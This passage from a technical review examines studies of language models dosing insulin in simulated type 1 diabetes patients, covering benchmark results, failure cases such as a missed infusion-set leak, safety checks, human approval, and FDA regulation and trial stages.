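In Sarkar's LLM-T1D, the language model proposes every dose, and the fixed rules described earlier can reduce or cancel it. This role makes the most sense for people who don't want to announce meals. The virtual patients ate 180 g of carbohydrate a day at random times, and the model received no notice of any meal. In the manual baseline, the patient took a bolus 20 minutes before eating and made realistic errors in counting carbohydrate.

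| | Time in range, adults | Failures, adults | Time in range, adolescents | Failures, adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dosing | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0% |
| The learned controller used as teacher | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 1.70% | 64.1% | 1.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

Compared with manual dosing, the Llama model gave adults about 53 more minutes a day with glucose in range, but more than four times as many failures, defined as glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL. For adolescents, it did worse on both measures. If the failure rate is per day, an adult using the model would have about six failures a year, compared with one under manual dosing.

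It is unclear what unit the figures use, though. Sarkar describes 100 simulated days for each of ten adults, or 1,000 days in total, and 0.35% of that is 3.5 days, which is not a whole number. The figures may average several sets of runs, or they may count something other than days.

Both language models did better than the teacher they were trained to imitate. Sarkar suggests that writing doses as text smooths out the teacher's most extreme commands. The safety rules may also explain the difference, since Sarkar describes the teacher as running on its own. Knowing how often the rules intervened would help settle this, but that figure is missing.

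The source of the results is also unclear. Sarkar's note to the table describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper on the teacher's algorithm, but it doesn't explain which numbers came from new simulations. The table is therefore weak evidence that a language model can control even a simulated pump.

### DiabAgent's 212 tasks

In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested direct control on a much wider range of problems using SweetBench, a set of 212 tasks. Each task covers three days for a virtual patient with a Dana-i pump and an imperfect sensor. The tasks come from 32 scenarios involving meals, leftover insulin, exercise, changing insulin needs, leaking infusion sites, sensor errors and illness.

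The language model made a decision every hour, plus up to six more a day for events such as alarms. Each time, it could take one action, such as giving insulin, requesting a fingerstick, replacing the infusion set or having the patient eat sugar.

The score combines three measures:

score = 0.50 × T + 0.35 × H + 0.15 × V

T is the percentage of time glucose is between 72 and 144 mg/dL. H is 100 if glucose never goes below 70 mg/dL, and falls steadily to zero as the time below 70 rises to 15%. V is 100 when the standard deviation of glucose is 18 mg/dL or less, and zero when it is 108 mg/dL or more.

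| Controller | Decision interval | Score | Time in 72–144 | Time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.5 | 54.6% | 0.4% |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.2 | 51.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.6 | 49.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.6 | 45.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.2 | 43.6% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.3 | 41.0% | 0.5% |
| Bolus calculator with extra rules | 15 min | 63.6 | 38.4% | 0.7% |
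| Bolus calculator | 15 min | 61.2 | 33.8% | 0.8% |

The last column is a calculation from the published values of H, and slightly understates the time below 70 if any run exceeded 15%.

Of the five language models, only Opus scored higher than OpenAPS, by 2.3 points. About 1.5 points of that lead came from time in range, 0.6 from steadier glucose and 0.3 from fewer lows. Li and colleagues give no margin of error. The two bolus calculators are poor comparisons because they dose for a meal only when someone reports it, and nobody reported any meals.

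A higher score doesn't always mean a safer controller. Each extra percentage point of time below 70 mg/dL lowers the score by 2.3 points, while each extra point of time in range raises it by 0.5. A controller's score would therefore rise if it added 14 minutes of low glucose a day but also added over 67 minutes in range. A reading of 40 mg/dL also counts the same in H as one of 65.

#### Was OpenAPS at a disadvantage?

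The target range probably helped the language models. It is narrower than the usual 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the prompt included the scoring formula and an instruction to prefer 90 to 108 mg/dL when that was safe. Li and colleagues don't describe tuning OpenAPS to the score, and they don't report results for the usual range. They also had to approximate parts of OpenAPS's meal detection and its adjustment to changing insulin sensitivity.

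The language models also had more options than OpenAPS, which Li and colleagues describe as adjusting only insulin. A language model could have the patient eat sugar at any hour. In practice, an OpenAPS user who felt their blood sugar was low would also eat something, and a patient might sleep through a language model's request to eat. The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* is more realistic here because it makes doses and meals depend on whether the patient complies.

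The 15-minute interval is another handicap. The approved systems that Royston and colleagues reviewed adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. Li and colleagues varied the interval for OpenAPS:

| Minutes between decisions | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAPS score | 71.2 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 59.5 | 56.8 |

When both ran hourly, Opus scored more than 10 points higher than OpenAPS, so it made better use of each decision. But a pump can easily run OpenAPS every five minutes. Shortening the interval from 30 minutes to 15 raised OpenAPS's score by 2.8 points, and another gain of that size would put it ahead of Opus. Li and colleagues didn't run the full set of tasks at five-minute intervals.

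#### Notes from earlier days

The language model could keep notes on how each patient responded to meals, activity and insulin. Li and colleagues tested the value of these notes by running Opus for seven days on six combinations of patient and scenario. The average score for the week was 71.1 when they erased the notes every night, 74.4 when they kept the notes, and 78.7 when they also added a nightly review that produced a plan for the next day. No patient's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL, so the improvement came almost entirely from time in range.

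These were single runs, but the gain grew over the week, as it should if the notes were useful. By the seventh day, the score was 73.9 without notes and 85.6 with notes and a review.

If the model wrongly records in its notes that a patient needs more insulin, that error can affect every dose until someone corrects it. A program should therefore never use the model's notes to loosen a dose limit. It should also store the readings behind each conclusion so that the model or a clinician can recheck that conclusion.

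#### What a written report adds

Li and colleagues also tested the main argument for using a language model, which is that it can use information the sensor doesn't carry. They gave Opus three levels of information in two scenarios, with hourly decisions:

| Information | Leaking infusion site | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Device readings and its own records | 55.2 | 82.1 |
| Also meal times and carbohydrate | 60.1 | 96.3 |
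| Also written reports from the person | 98.4 | 97.9 |

More frequent decisions helped much less. With only device information, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added 10.5 points in the leak scenario and 3.7 in the exercise scenario. Deciding every 15 minutes also used about four times as much input text as deciding hourly.

In the exercise scenario, nearly all the gain came from meal times and amounts, which a conventional controller can also use. The leak scenario is better evidence for a language model, because only the written reports made a large difference there. But Li and colleagues didn't give the same facts to a conventional controller in a form it could read. A program could turn a report of a leak into an instruction to replace the infusion set, while OpenAPS continued to set the doses.

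### Supervising a fast controller

A supervisor doesn't have to react to every reading, because the controller underneath does that. Li and colleagues compared the arrangements in three scenarios, using a DASH pump and a faster-acting insulin:

| | Overlapping slow meals | Stress that passes | Eating again after illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone, every 5 minutes | 71.8 | 79.1 | 67.7 |
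| Opus alone, hourly | 80.6 | 80.2 | 74.7 |
| Opus and the controller | 85.2 | 82.8 | 74.5 |

No patient went below 70 mg/dL in any of these runs. Adding the controller helped Opus in two scenarios and made almost no difference in the third. Opus also beat the five-minute controller in all three, which suggests that its lead in the main test doesn't come only from the 15-minute interval, but there was only one run of each kind. Li and colleagues describe this controller as adjusting basal delivery, whereas the OpenAPS baseline in the main test could also give small automatic boluses.

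The supervisor can also switch off the protection that makes this role safer. In DiabAgent, a temporary basal rate set by the language model overrides the controller until the rate expires or the model cancels it. If the model sets 150% for two hours and the person starts to exercise, the controller can't reduce the rate. A better rule would let the controller reduce insulin at any time, even when the supervisor has set a higher rate. A program could then allow long reductions but only short increases.

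### Averaging two doses

Another way to combine a language model with a controller is to mix their doses. Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, in *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, presented in July 2026, did this with a learned controller and Falcon-RW-1B, a small language model. Every three minutes, a fixed rule chose one of three mixtures:

- the controller's dose alone, if the controller was confident and the two doses differed by less than 0.01 U per minute
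- 40% of the controller's dose plus 60% of the language model's, if the controller was very uncertain
- the average of the two doses in all other cases

A safety layer then stopped insulin below 90 mg/dL and limited it at higher readings.

Lops and colleagues write that when the controller is confident, it mostly determines the insulin rate. By their formula, the controller's rate has full weight only when the language model's rate already matches it. Whenever the two rates differ by 0.01 U per minute (0.6 U per hour) or more, the language model's rate has at least half the weight.

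Averaging is a poor safety check because it makes a mistake smaller without removing it. The controller receives an estimate of insulin on board, but the language model receives only glucose, announced carbohydrate and the time. Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL and enough insulin is already active to bring it down. The controller proposes 0 U and the language model proposes 5 U, so the average is 2.5 U, which is still 2.5 U too much. By contrast, GlucOS, described earlier, limits the total excess over three hours, so repeated mistakes can't keep adding up.

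The advice itself contained little medical knowledge. Lops and colleagues trained the language model on invented examples in which the dose followed one formula, with random noise added:

dose = 0.05 × (glucose − 100)

The formula assumes that one unit of insulin lowers anyone's glucose by 20 mg/dL, and it ignores food and insulin on board. The researchers didn't test a program that calculates the formula directly, so the results don't show that the language model added anything beyond the formula.

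In simulations of ten adults over 20 days each, the combination averaged 86.0% time in range, compared with 71.8% for the controller alone. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.3% to 2.4%. The controller had trained for only 16 simulated days, so it may have been easy to improve on. The combination also used 15% more insulin, and Lops and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain.

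The combination improved the average, but its effect varied widely between patients. One adult's time below 70 fell from 20.7% to zero, while another's rose from 0.3% to 11.3%, or about 2.7 hours a day, on almost the same total insulin. A check on each patient would have rejected the combination for the second adult.

### Fifty-nine valid boluses for a leaking pump

Scenario E04 of SweetBench, the leaking-pump simulation described earlier, models an adolescent girl whose sensor also reads too high at times. The pump accepted 59 of Opus's 60 boluses, but the treatment failed. Her glucose was between 72 and 144 mg/dL for 10.7% of the time under Opus, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS.

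Opus kept attributing her high glucose to unreported food or a change in her insulin needs, either of which could have been true. Replacing the infusion set 13 hours into the run raised insulin delivery from 15% to 100%, but each time the leak came back, Opus went back to these explanations and gave more insulin. At 50 hours, with the sensor reading at the top of its range, Opus gave another 2.5 U.

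The pump itself may not detect such a fault. Modern pumps can monitor pressure in the tubing, but *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that many infusion-set failures don't trigger the pressure alarm.

#### Comparing the expected and actual response

A check like the biological invariant in GlucOS could catch the mistake by comparing how far glucose fell with how far it should have fallen. Suppose one unit lowers the girl's glucose by 40 mg/dL, her background insulin is adequate and she hasn't eaten. On the two-compartment curve used earlier, just under half of a 2.5 U dose acts within two hours, so her glucose should fall by about 48 mg/dL. If only 15% of the dose gets through, it falls by about 7 mg/dL. Most of the background insulin would leak out too, so her glucose would probably rise.

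One weak response doesn't prove there is a leak. At 10 g of carbohydrate per unit, a 10 g snack would also explain the missing 40 mg/dL. But food becomes a less plausible explanation with each such dose. After four, the missing insulin totals 8.5 U, and she would need to have eaten 85 g of carbohydrate without anyone reporting it.

If two corrections in a row have less than half the expected effect, the program could refuse further boluses through that site, request a fingerstick, ask about food and tell the person to replace the infusion set. If the next dose works normally, the site was probably at fault. The program should repeat these steps each time the pattern returns, whatever explanation the model gives. A missed leak can lead to ketoacidosis, which is worse than wasting an infusion set on a false alarm.

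Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, tested a similar idea on records from real patients. Their alarm required three signs at once:

- average glucose over the past hour had been above the 24-hour average for long enough, or by enough
- estimated insulin in the blood was at least 40% above its 24-hour average
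- glucose was still rising

The alarm caught 71.8% of infusion-set failures in the records used to develop it and did about as well on two other sets of records. It gave about two false alarms a week. Among patients who had recorded their meals, 80% of false alarms came within two hours of eating, probably because the meal dose had been too small.

It was also slow. Half of the detections took more than about four hours, and by then glucose was typically near 290 mg/dL. Detection at about four hours would still have come more than eight hours before Opus replaced the infusion set on the first day.

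The alarm might have missed the second leak in E04, because it compares the past hour with the past day. The site had been leaking for more than half of that day, so the 24-hour averages for glucose and insulin were probably already high. A program could avoid this by comparing each response with the person's normal days.

### Finding a biased sensor

Opus did much better in scenario F06, described earlier, scoring 72.8 compared with 48.5 for OpenAPS. In that scenario, a nine-year-old girl's sensor failed to show low glucose after missed breakfasts. It read about 94 mg/dL on the first morning and 91 on the second, while fingersticks gave 50 and 51.

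Opus chose a time for the fingerstick when it would have revealed the low. A fixed rule might not have done as well. In the closed-loop trial described in *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, participants checked the sensor before breakfast and the evening meal, and recalibrated it if it read more than 54 mg/dL too high. The errors in F06, 44 and 40 mg/dL, were too small to require recalibration under that rule. The trial's system suspended insulin at a sensor reading of 77 mg/dL or less, so a reading of 94 wouldn't have triggered a suspension either.

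Opus tested different things in the two cases. A fingerstick can show directly that a sensor is wrong, and Opus used one on each of the first two mornings before giving sugar. In E04, fingersticks confirmed that her glucose was high but couldn't show why. Testing for a leak meant replacing the infusion set and watching the effect of the next dose, which Opus did only once.

Opus also chose reversible actions in another case, where a woman skipped meals and exercised for long periods. It inferred that she may have exercised without reporting it, so it gave her sugar and temporarily reduced her background insulin. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL 2.6% of the time, compared with 6.1% under OpenAPS. When the cause is uncertain, a program could allow reductions like these more readily than extra insulin, as long as it limits their duration.

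### What a person can usefully approve

One safeguard is to ask the person to approve each dose, but the requests would be so frequent that many people would probably start approving them without reading. In E04, there would have been a request every 72 minutes on average, day and night, or 20 a day. These would add to the alarms users already receive for high, low and fast-changing glucose, sensor faults, low batteries and interruptions to automated delivery, as *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* describes.

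Even an attentive user can't work out in their head how a 2.5 U dose will combine with four earlier ones, so a program should calculate this. Users do know whether they have eaten, whether they are about to exercise and whether the skin around the infusion site is wet. The carbohydrate amounts they enter are less reliable, since people often misestimate carbohydrates or fail to enter them, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*.

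Specialists can find this kind of review difficult too, because they have to stay alert for occasional harmful recommendations among mostly good ones. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five endocrinologists rated 300 treatment recommendations from three fine-tuned models. Every model's average usefulness rating was above 4 out of 5, yet at least one of them considered 32 of the recommendations, about one in ten, potentially risky.

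#### Does a fluent explanation help?

Explaining advice may make people more likely to follow it without improving their decisions. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) tested this with 45 people without diabetes, who chose whether an imaginary patient should take a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. A computer gave them advice that was right two-thirds of the time. People who also saw an explanation followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong, and didn't make significantly more correct decisions. The study was small and the choice was simple, but this is the closest available test of explanations for insulin advice.

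Doctors show a similar pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong and a physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to spot.

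Agreement between two parts of a system can be just as persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both photos and specifications. People followed the advice more when they were shown that the two assessments agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. An approval screen that shows that the language model and the simulator agree could have the same effect, even when both use the same wrong value for insulin sensitivity.

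One explanation in LLM-T1D sounds convincing but conflicts with the glucose readings. Sarkar reports that human evaluation found over 90% of the model's explanations consistent with the data, but doesn't describe the evaluators. The conflicting explanation, which is called "outstanding", justifies giving no insulin by citing "a fast downward trend" from a current reading of 165 mg/dL. The three earlier readings are listed as 150, 130 and 200. If the newest is listed first, which fits Sarkar's other examples, glucose had fallen from 200 to 130 and then risen to 165. The model was repeating the word "falling" from its prompt, and the evaluation didn't catch the error.

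#### Asking about facts instead of doses

Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that how people rely on advice depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether it is explained. The model's rationale can help if a program uses it to find claims the person can check. In E04, Opus assumed the girl had eaten unrecorded food. An approval screen could have displayed the question, "Have you eaten since your last meal entry?" If she had answered no, the food explanation would have failed, and the program could have prompted her to look at the infusion site.

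The question has to come before the dose and should not suggest an answer. A person asked "Approve 2.5 U for your snack?" may confirm a snack they never ate. If nobody replies, the program should withhold the extra bolus and leave the background controller running. If glucose also stays high, the program should sound an alarm loud enough to wake someone, because the controller's insulin may not be reaching the body.

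## Rules and evidence for use in patients

A company needs FDA authorization to sell an insulin-dosing system in the United States. The agency regulates the sensor, the pump and the control algorithm as separate devices, so a company can submit a new algorithm alone, for use with sensors and pumps that already have clearance.

| Part | The FDA's name for it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitoring system | 21 CFR 862.1355 |
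| Controller | Interoperable automated glycemic controller | 21 CFR 862.1356 |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled infusion pump | 21 CFR 880.5730 |

In February 2026, for example, the FDA cleared a Medtronic controller that consists entirely of software. It has no user interface of its own, so users change settings and receive alerts through the pump or an app (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

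By law, a new type of device starts in class III, the strictest class, however low its risk. Tandem asked the FDA to place its t:slim X2 pump, and later its Control-IQ algorithm, in class II. The FDA agreed to both requests in 2019 and attached conditions called special controls. Makers of later devices can use a shorter route, the 510(k), if they meet those conditions and show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

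### Where a language model would fit

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) defines a controller as a device that calculates doses from inputs such as glucose and commands a pump to deliver them. The definition doesn't mention the type of algorithm, so it would probably cover a language model that sends dose commands to a pump. The maker would then need clinical data from the intended users in realistic situations, which simulated patients can't provide. The FDA can also require the maker to keep collecting data after launch to look for rare harms.

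Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* describes a separate rule for software that recommends changes to insulin treatment without commanding a pump. A language model that advises on doses would fit this description better.

A supervisor is harder to classify because it changes doses while another algorithm is running the pump. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) lists conflicting commands as a risk because they can make the pump deliver too much or too little. DiabAgent's temporary basal rates override the controller underneath, and a maker would have to resolve this kind of conflict.

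### Dose limits and lost connections

The pump's label has to give its smallest and largest basal rates and boluses, and the step size for each. A program needs these numbers to check whether the pump can execute a plan. Neither the controller rule nor the pump rule sets a maximum dose in units.

Both devices must also keep operating safely when they receive data outside their specified bounds. For example, a pump with a 25 U maximum must not deliver insulin unsafely when it receives a command for 50 U. The mistaken 11 U dose is within the bounds, so this requirement wouldn't stop it.

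The label must also describe the pump's accuracy. The FDA suggests sorting test boluses into bands that run from under 25% to over 250% of the commanded amount. The GlucOS proofs assume that the pump is never off by more than 1%. The bands are a reason to question that assumption, although they don't show how often large errors occur.

If the controller and pump lose contact, treatment has to stay safe during the gap and after they reconnect. One solution the FDA mentions is for the pump to return to a safe, pre-programmed rate. Similarly, Innolitics reports that the Omnipod 5 gives no more than the programmed background insulin after 20 minutes without sensor readings.

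A language model's plan can complicate this fallback. Suppose the model raises the basal rate to 150% of normal for two hours, and the phone loses its connection ten minutes later. If only the phone stores the end time, the higher rate could continue indefinitely. The pump should store the end time itself and return to the normal rate early if the connection fails.

Both devices must log commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. To investigate a dose proposed by a language model, engineers would also need the model's version, the text it received, its answer and the checking program's decision.

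A cleared controller can make mistakes. When the FDA authorized Control-IQ in 2019, it warned that incorrect calculations and delayed insulin delivery "can still occur", MobiHealthNews reported.

### Guidance for all closed-loop devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives broader, non-binding recommendations for insulin systems and for devices that control anaesthesia, breathing, blood pressure and body temperature.

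The FDA recommends considering a limit on the total amount of a drug delivered, including any that the body hasn't yet responded to. For insulin, this is a limit on insulin on board. The FDA also recommends that when a device returns to automatic control, it ask the user what treatment they gave in the meantime, which would include a dose from an insulin pen.

A device should also warn the user when it can't control the patient safely, for example when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. A similar warning based on repeated boluses could have helped in the leaking-pump simulation.

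The FDA expects that developers will generally run computer tests of a device on a different patient model from the one they used to design it. It also recommends comparing the model's predictions with independent data. Banerjee and Gupta used the same estimated parameters to write each plan and to test it, so their method doesn't keep the design and test models separate.

If a device's instructions rely on the user to notice danger and intervene, the maker should provide test results showing that this works. A screen for approving a language model's doses would need such evidence.

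#### When the model changes

The guidance gives no specific recommendations for the machine-learning parts of a device, but it advises makers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency first. Makers should still describe the model and its training, and explain how the data represent the intended patients. A company that licenses a general-purpose language model may not know enough about the training data to do this.

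The company may not control updates to the model either. The FDA recommends that device makers have a process for detecting changes to third-party components and checking whether the device still meets its specifications. The simplest way to do this for a language model is to use a fixed version and repeat the tests before switching to another. A newer model can be worse at a particular task, as GPT-5.1 was at giving consistent carbohydrate estimates.

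### MODI and dosing without a doctor's approval

In September 2026, the FDA cleared MODI, an app from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes that recommends insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes who use injections. A doctor must prescribe the app but doesn't have to set it up or approve each dose change, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*.

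MODI can adjust long-acting insulin alone or with mealtime insulin. It uses CGM readings and the patient's own record of injections (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*), so it depends on a complete injection record, as a language-model adviser would.

The clearance shows that the FDA will allow software to change a patient's doses without a clinician reviewing each change. It isn't a precedent for language models, because neither Pennic nor The Jerusalem Post identifies the type of algorithm MODI uses. MODI's patients also inject themselves and can decline a recommendation, whereas a language model that commands a pump would remove that last chance to stop a dose.

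### What the FDA accepted in 2008

Developers of insulin algorithms have relied heavily on the UVA/Padova simulator, which Banerjee and Gupta also used. On 18 January 2008, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials, according to Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers. Three months later, the agency allowed a human trial at the University of Virginia on the basis of simulation alone.

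The acceptance let researchers skip animal trials, but they still had to test their algorithms in people. It applied to certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms, and to 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). The simulator can get through a full simulated day in under two seconds, but the review *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in people.

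In early human trials, patients using closed-loop systems had hypoglycaemia much more often than the simulator's virtual patients did, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). The developers revised the simulator, and the FDA accepted the changes in 2013. The developers then compared the new version with 96 glucose records from 24 people, and the frequency of hypoglycaemia matched well. All the records followed a dinner of about 71 g of carbohydrate or a breakfast of about 53 g, so the comparison is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate when a patient skips a meal.

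Another gap in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator was that a virtual patient's glucose responded identically to the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, which extended the simulator's valid use from a single meal to a single day. A 24-hour plan that passes on an older version could still fail in a patient because the patient is more sensitive to insulin at certain hours.

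The simulator the FDA accepted also doesn't model physical activity, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out. The FDA's acceptance therefore doesn't support Banerjee and Gupta's "safe" results for exercise.

Researchers often use fewer virtual patients than the FDA accepted. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* used ten adults from an open-source version of the simulator. *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* began with a 30-patient educational version and excluded two children whose glucose varied excessively. Excluding difficult patients can make an algorithm look safer than it is. The paper then repeated its main experiments on the full set of 100 adults.

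Anything that researchers add to a simulator needs its own evidence of realism. Li and colleagues' DiabetSim includes leaking infusion sites and faulty sensors, which make the tests more demanding. Evidence that the simulated meals are realistic would not show that these faults are too.

### From simulation to daily use

Developers can add risk gradually by giving the new system control of a real person's insulin only in the last two steps.

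| Step | Who controls the insulin | What the step can test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | New system, on virtual patients | Many combinations of meals, faults and patients |
| Replay on recorded data | Nobody; the doses are in the past | Forecasts, alarms and impossible commands |
| Silent running | The patient's existing system | Late, missing and contradictory live data |
| Supervised trial | New system, with staff present | The effect of its doses on real patients |
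| Outpatient trial | New system, at home | Ordinary life over weeks or months |

Replay works well for a program that only detects events. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a detector for food eaten without insulin, developed using recorded data from five people that included 55 such snacks. All the comparison periods without food began two hours after a snack, so the test couldn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms at other times.

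Replay can't test a new dose without a simulator, because the recording shows only what happened after the old one.

In silent running, the language model receives live data and writes plans, but nobody carries them out. The checking program records which plans it would have rejected. Suppose 20 people take part for 30 days and the model makes a decision every hour, making 14,400 decisions in all. If none of the commands that pass the checks is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous commands is probably below 1 in 4,800, assuming the decisions are independent. At a rate of 1 in 4,800, each user would still receive a dangerous command about every 200 days.

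Reviewers would also need to judge which commands were dangerous without seeing their effects. They should make these judgments before learning the checking program's verdict, or they may overlook the same mistakes it did.

Controlled laboratory testing is essential before home use, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*. In the laboratory, staff can measure glucose, stop the pump and treat low blood glucose quickly. They can also delay a meal while observing the participant. Kovatchev (2018), in *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, describes hospital studies of conventional closed-loop systems from 2008 to 2012, followed by about six years of outpatient studies.

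The language-model dosing studies are still at the first two steps. Banerjee and Gupta, Sarkar, Lops and colleagues, and Li and colleagues tested doses on virtual patients. Zeng and colleagues tested parts of DIETS on stored records. None of these studies ran a language model silently beside a patient's existing system or let one deliver insulin to a person. GlucOS delivered insulin to one person, but it did not use a language model.

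Some patients have begun outpatient use before the research has reached that stage. They ask a chatbot for pump settings and enter them, usually with no program checking the settings and nobody recording the results.

### The 2026 standard for fully closed-loop systems

An outpatient trial also needs a definition of success, and the roadmap by Marks and colleagues provides one for fully closed-loop systems. It applies the same standards to every technology, including artificial intelligence and pumps that deliver more than one hormone.

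The main measure is time in tight range, the share of time glucose spends between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Isaacs reports that the roadmap uses it because recent evidence links it more closely to damage in small blood vessels than ordinary time in range.

| Class | Time between 70 and 140 mg/dL | Time below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 50% | Under 1% |
| 2 | Over 70% | Under 1% |
| 1 | Over 90% | Under 1% |

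Class 3 roughly corresponds to keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 70% of the time. Vivera exceeded 70% without meal announcements, so it could probably meet this standard, at least in people who already manage their diabetes well.

In Li and colleagues' main test, which used a similar range, Opus and OpenAPS both averaged slightly above the Class 3 threshold. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the scores may understate how well the systems would do on ordinary days. But tests on virtual patients can't show whether a system meets the roadmap's other requirements, which concern how people feel.

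Trials must enrol representative participants and measure diabetes distress and quality of life. People who start with poor scores should improve meaningfully, and those already doing well shouldn't get worse. A language model that keeps glucose in range but sends 20 approval requests a day could fail this test.

The roadmap also has a Class 1a, which adds a 30-minute moderate-exercise test in which glucose must never fall below 54 mg/dL. Participants start in the tight range and have eaten no carbohydrate for two hours, which limits their insulin on board. Passing therefore doesn't show that the system is safe for someone who goes running soon after lunch.

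### Anaesthesia, blood pressure and ventilation

Hospitals use closed-loop control for conditions that change faster than blood glucose. An anaesthesia system can adjust a drug's dose using brain-wave signals, and a ventilator can adjust oxygen using a finger sensor. Other systems control blood pressure by changing a drug's infusion rate.

Some insulin checks also work for other drug-delivery devices with little change. A program can compare a command with the device's limits, record what the device delivered, and count any drug that has yet to act. It would need different values for each drug and patient.

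The fallback needs more thought when even a short break in treatment is dangerous. A person can usually manage without new insulin for half an hour, but a patient on a ventilator can't go without oxygen. The FDA gives the example of a system that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas, which should never let the oxygen level fall below 21%, about the level in ordinary air. A checking program therefore has to reject doses that are too low as well as those that are too high. If it rejects a language model's command, the device should continue with a safe setting while staff take over.

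There is also less time to write a new plan. The minute or so that Banerjee and Gupta's system needed could be too long when blood pressure is falling. A language model would be better suited to slower decisions, such as proposing a target or preparing for the next phase of an operation, while a conventional controller makes the rapid adjustments.

Several controllers may treat the same patient at once. Anaesthetic drugs can lower blood pressure, so if one controller increases the anaesthetic, another may respond by giving more of a drug that raises blood pressure. The monitor could show a steady pressure while both doses climb. The FDA warns that automation can hide a patient's deterioration this way. The program should therefore track the doses as well as the readings, and any simulation has to include both drugs.

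Sensors can fail when staff most need them. Electrical surgical tools can disturb brain-wave signals, and finger sensors can measure blood oxygen less accurately when it is low. A second measurement would help the program tell whether the sensor is failing or the patient is getting worse, much as a fingerstick test helps check a glucose sensor's reading.

Having trained staff present is an advantage because they can examine the patient and take over. They can't approve an adjustment every few seconds, though, so it makes more sense for them to approve the target and the limits. The FDA warns that people who supervise automation may pay less attention and gradually lose the skills they need to intervene. It suggests letting staff experience automation failures in practice sessions.

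Developers would need a separate patient model for each type of closed-loop device. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* compares insulin delivery with automated delivery of the anaesthetic propofol, and treats the artificial pancreas as the leading example of simulated trials for closed-loop devices. The FDA accepts the UVA/Padova simulator only for insulin treatments, so a propofol plan would have to pass tests on a model validated for propofol.
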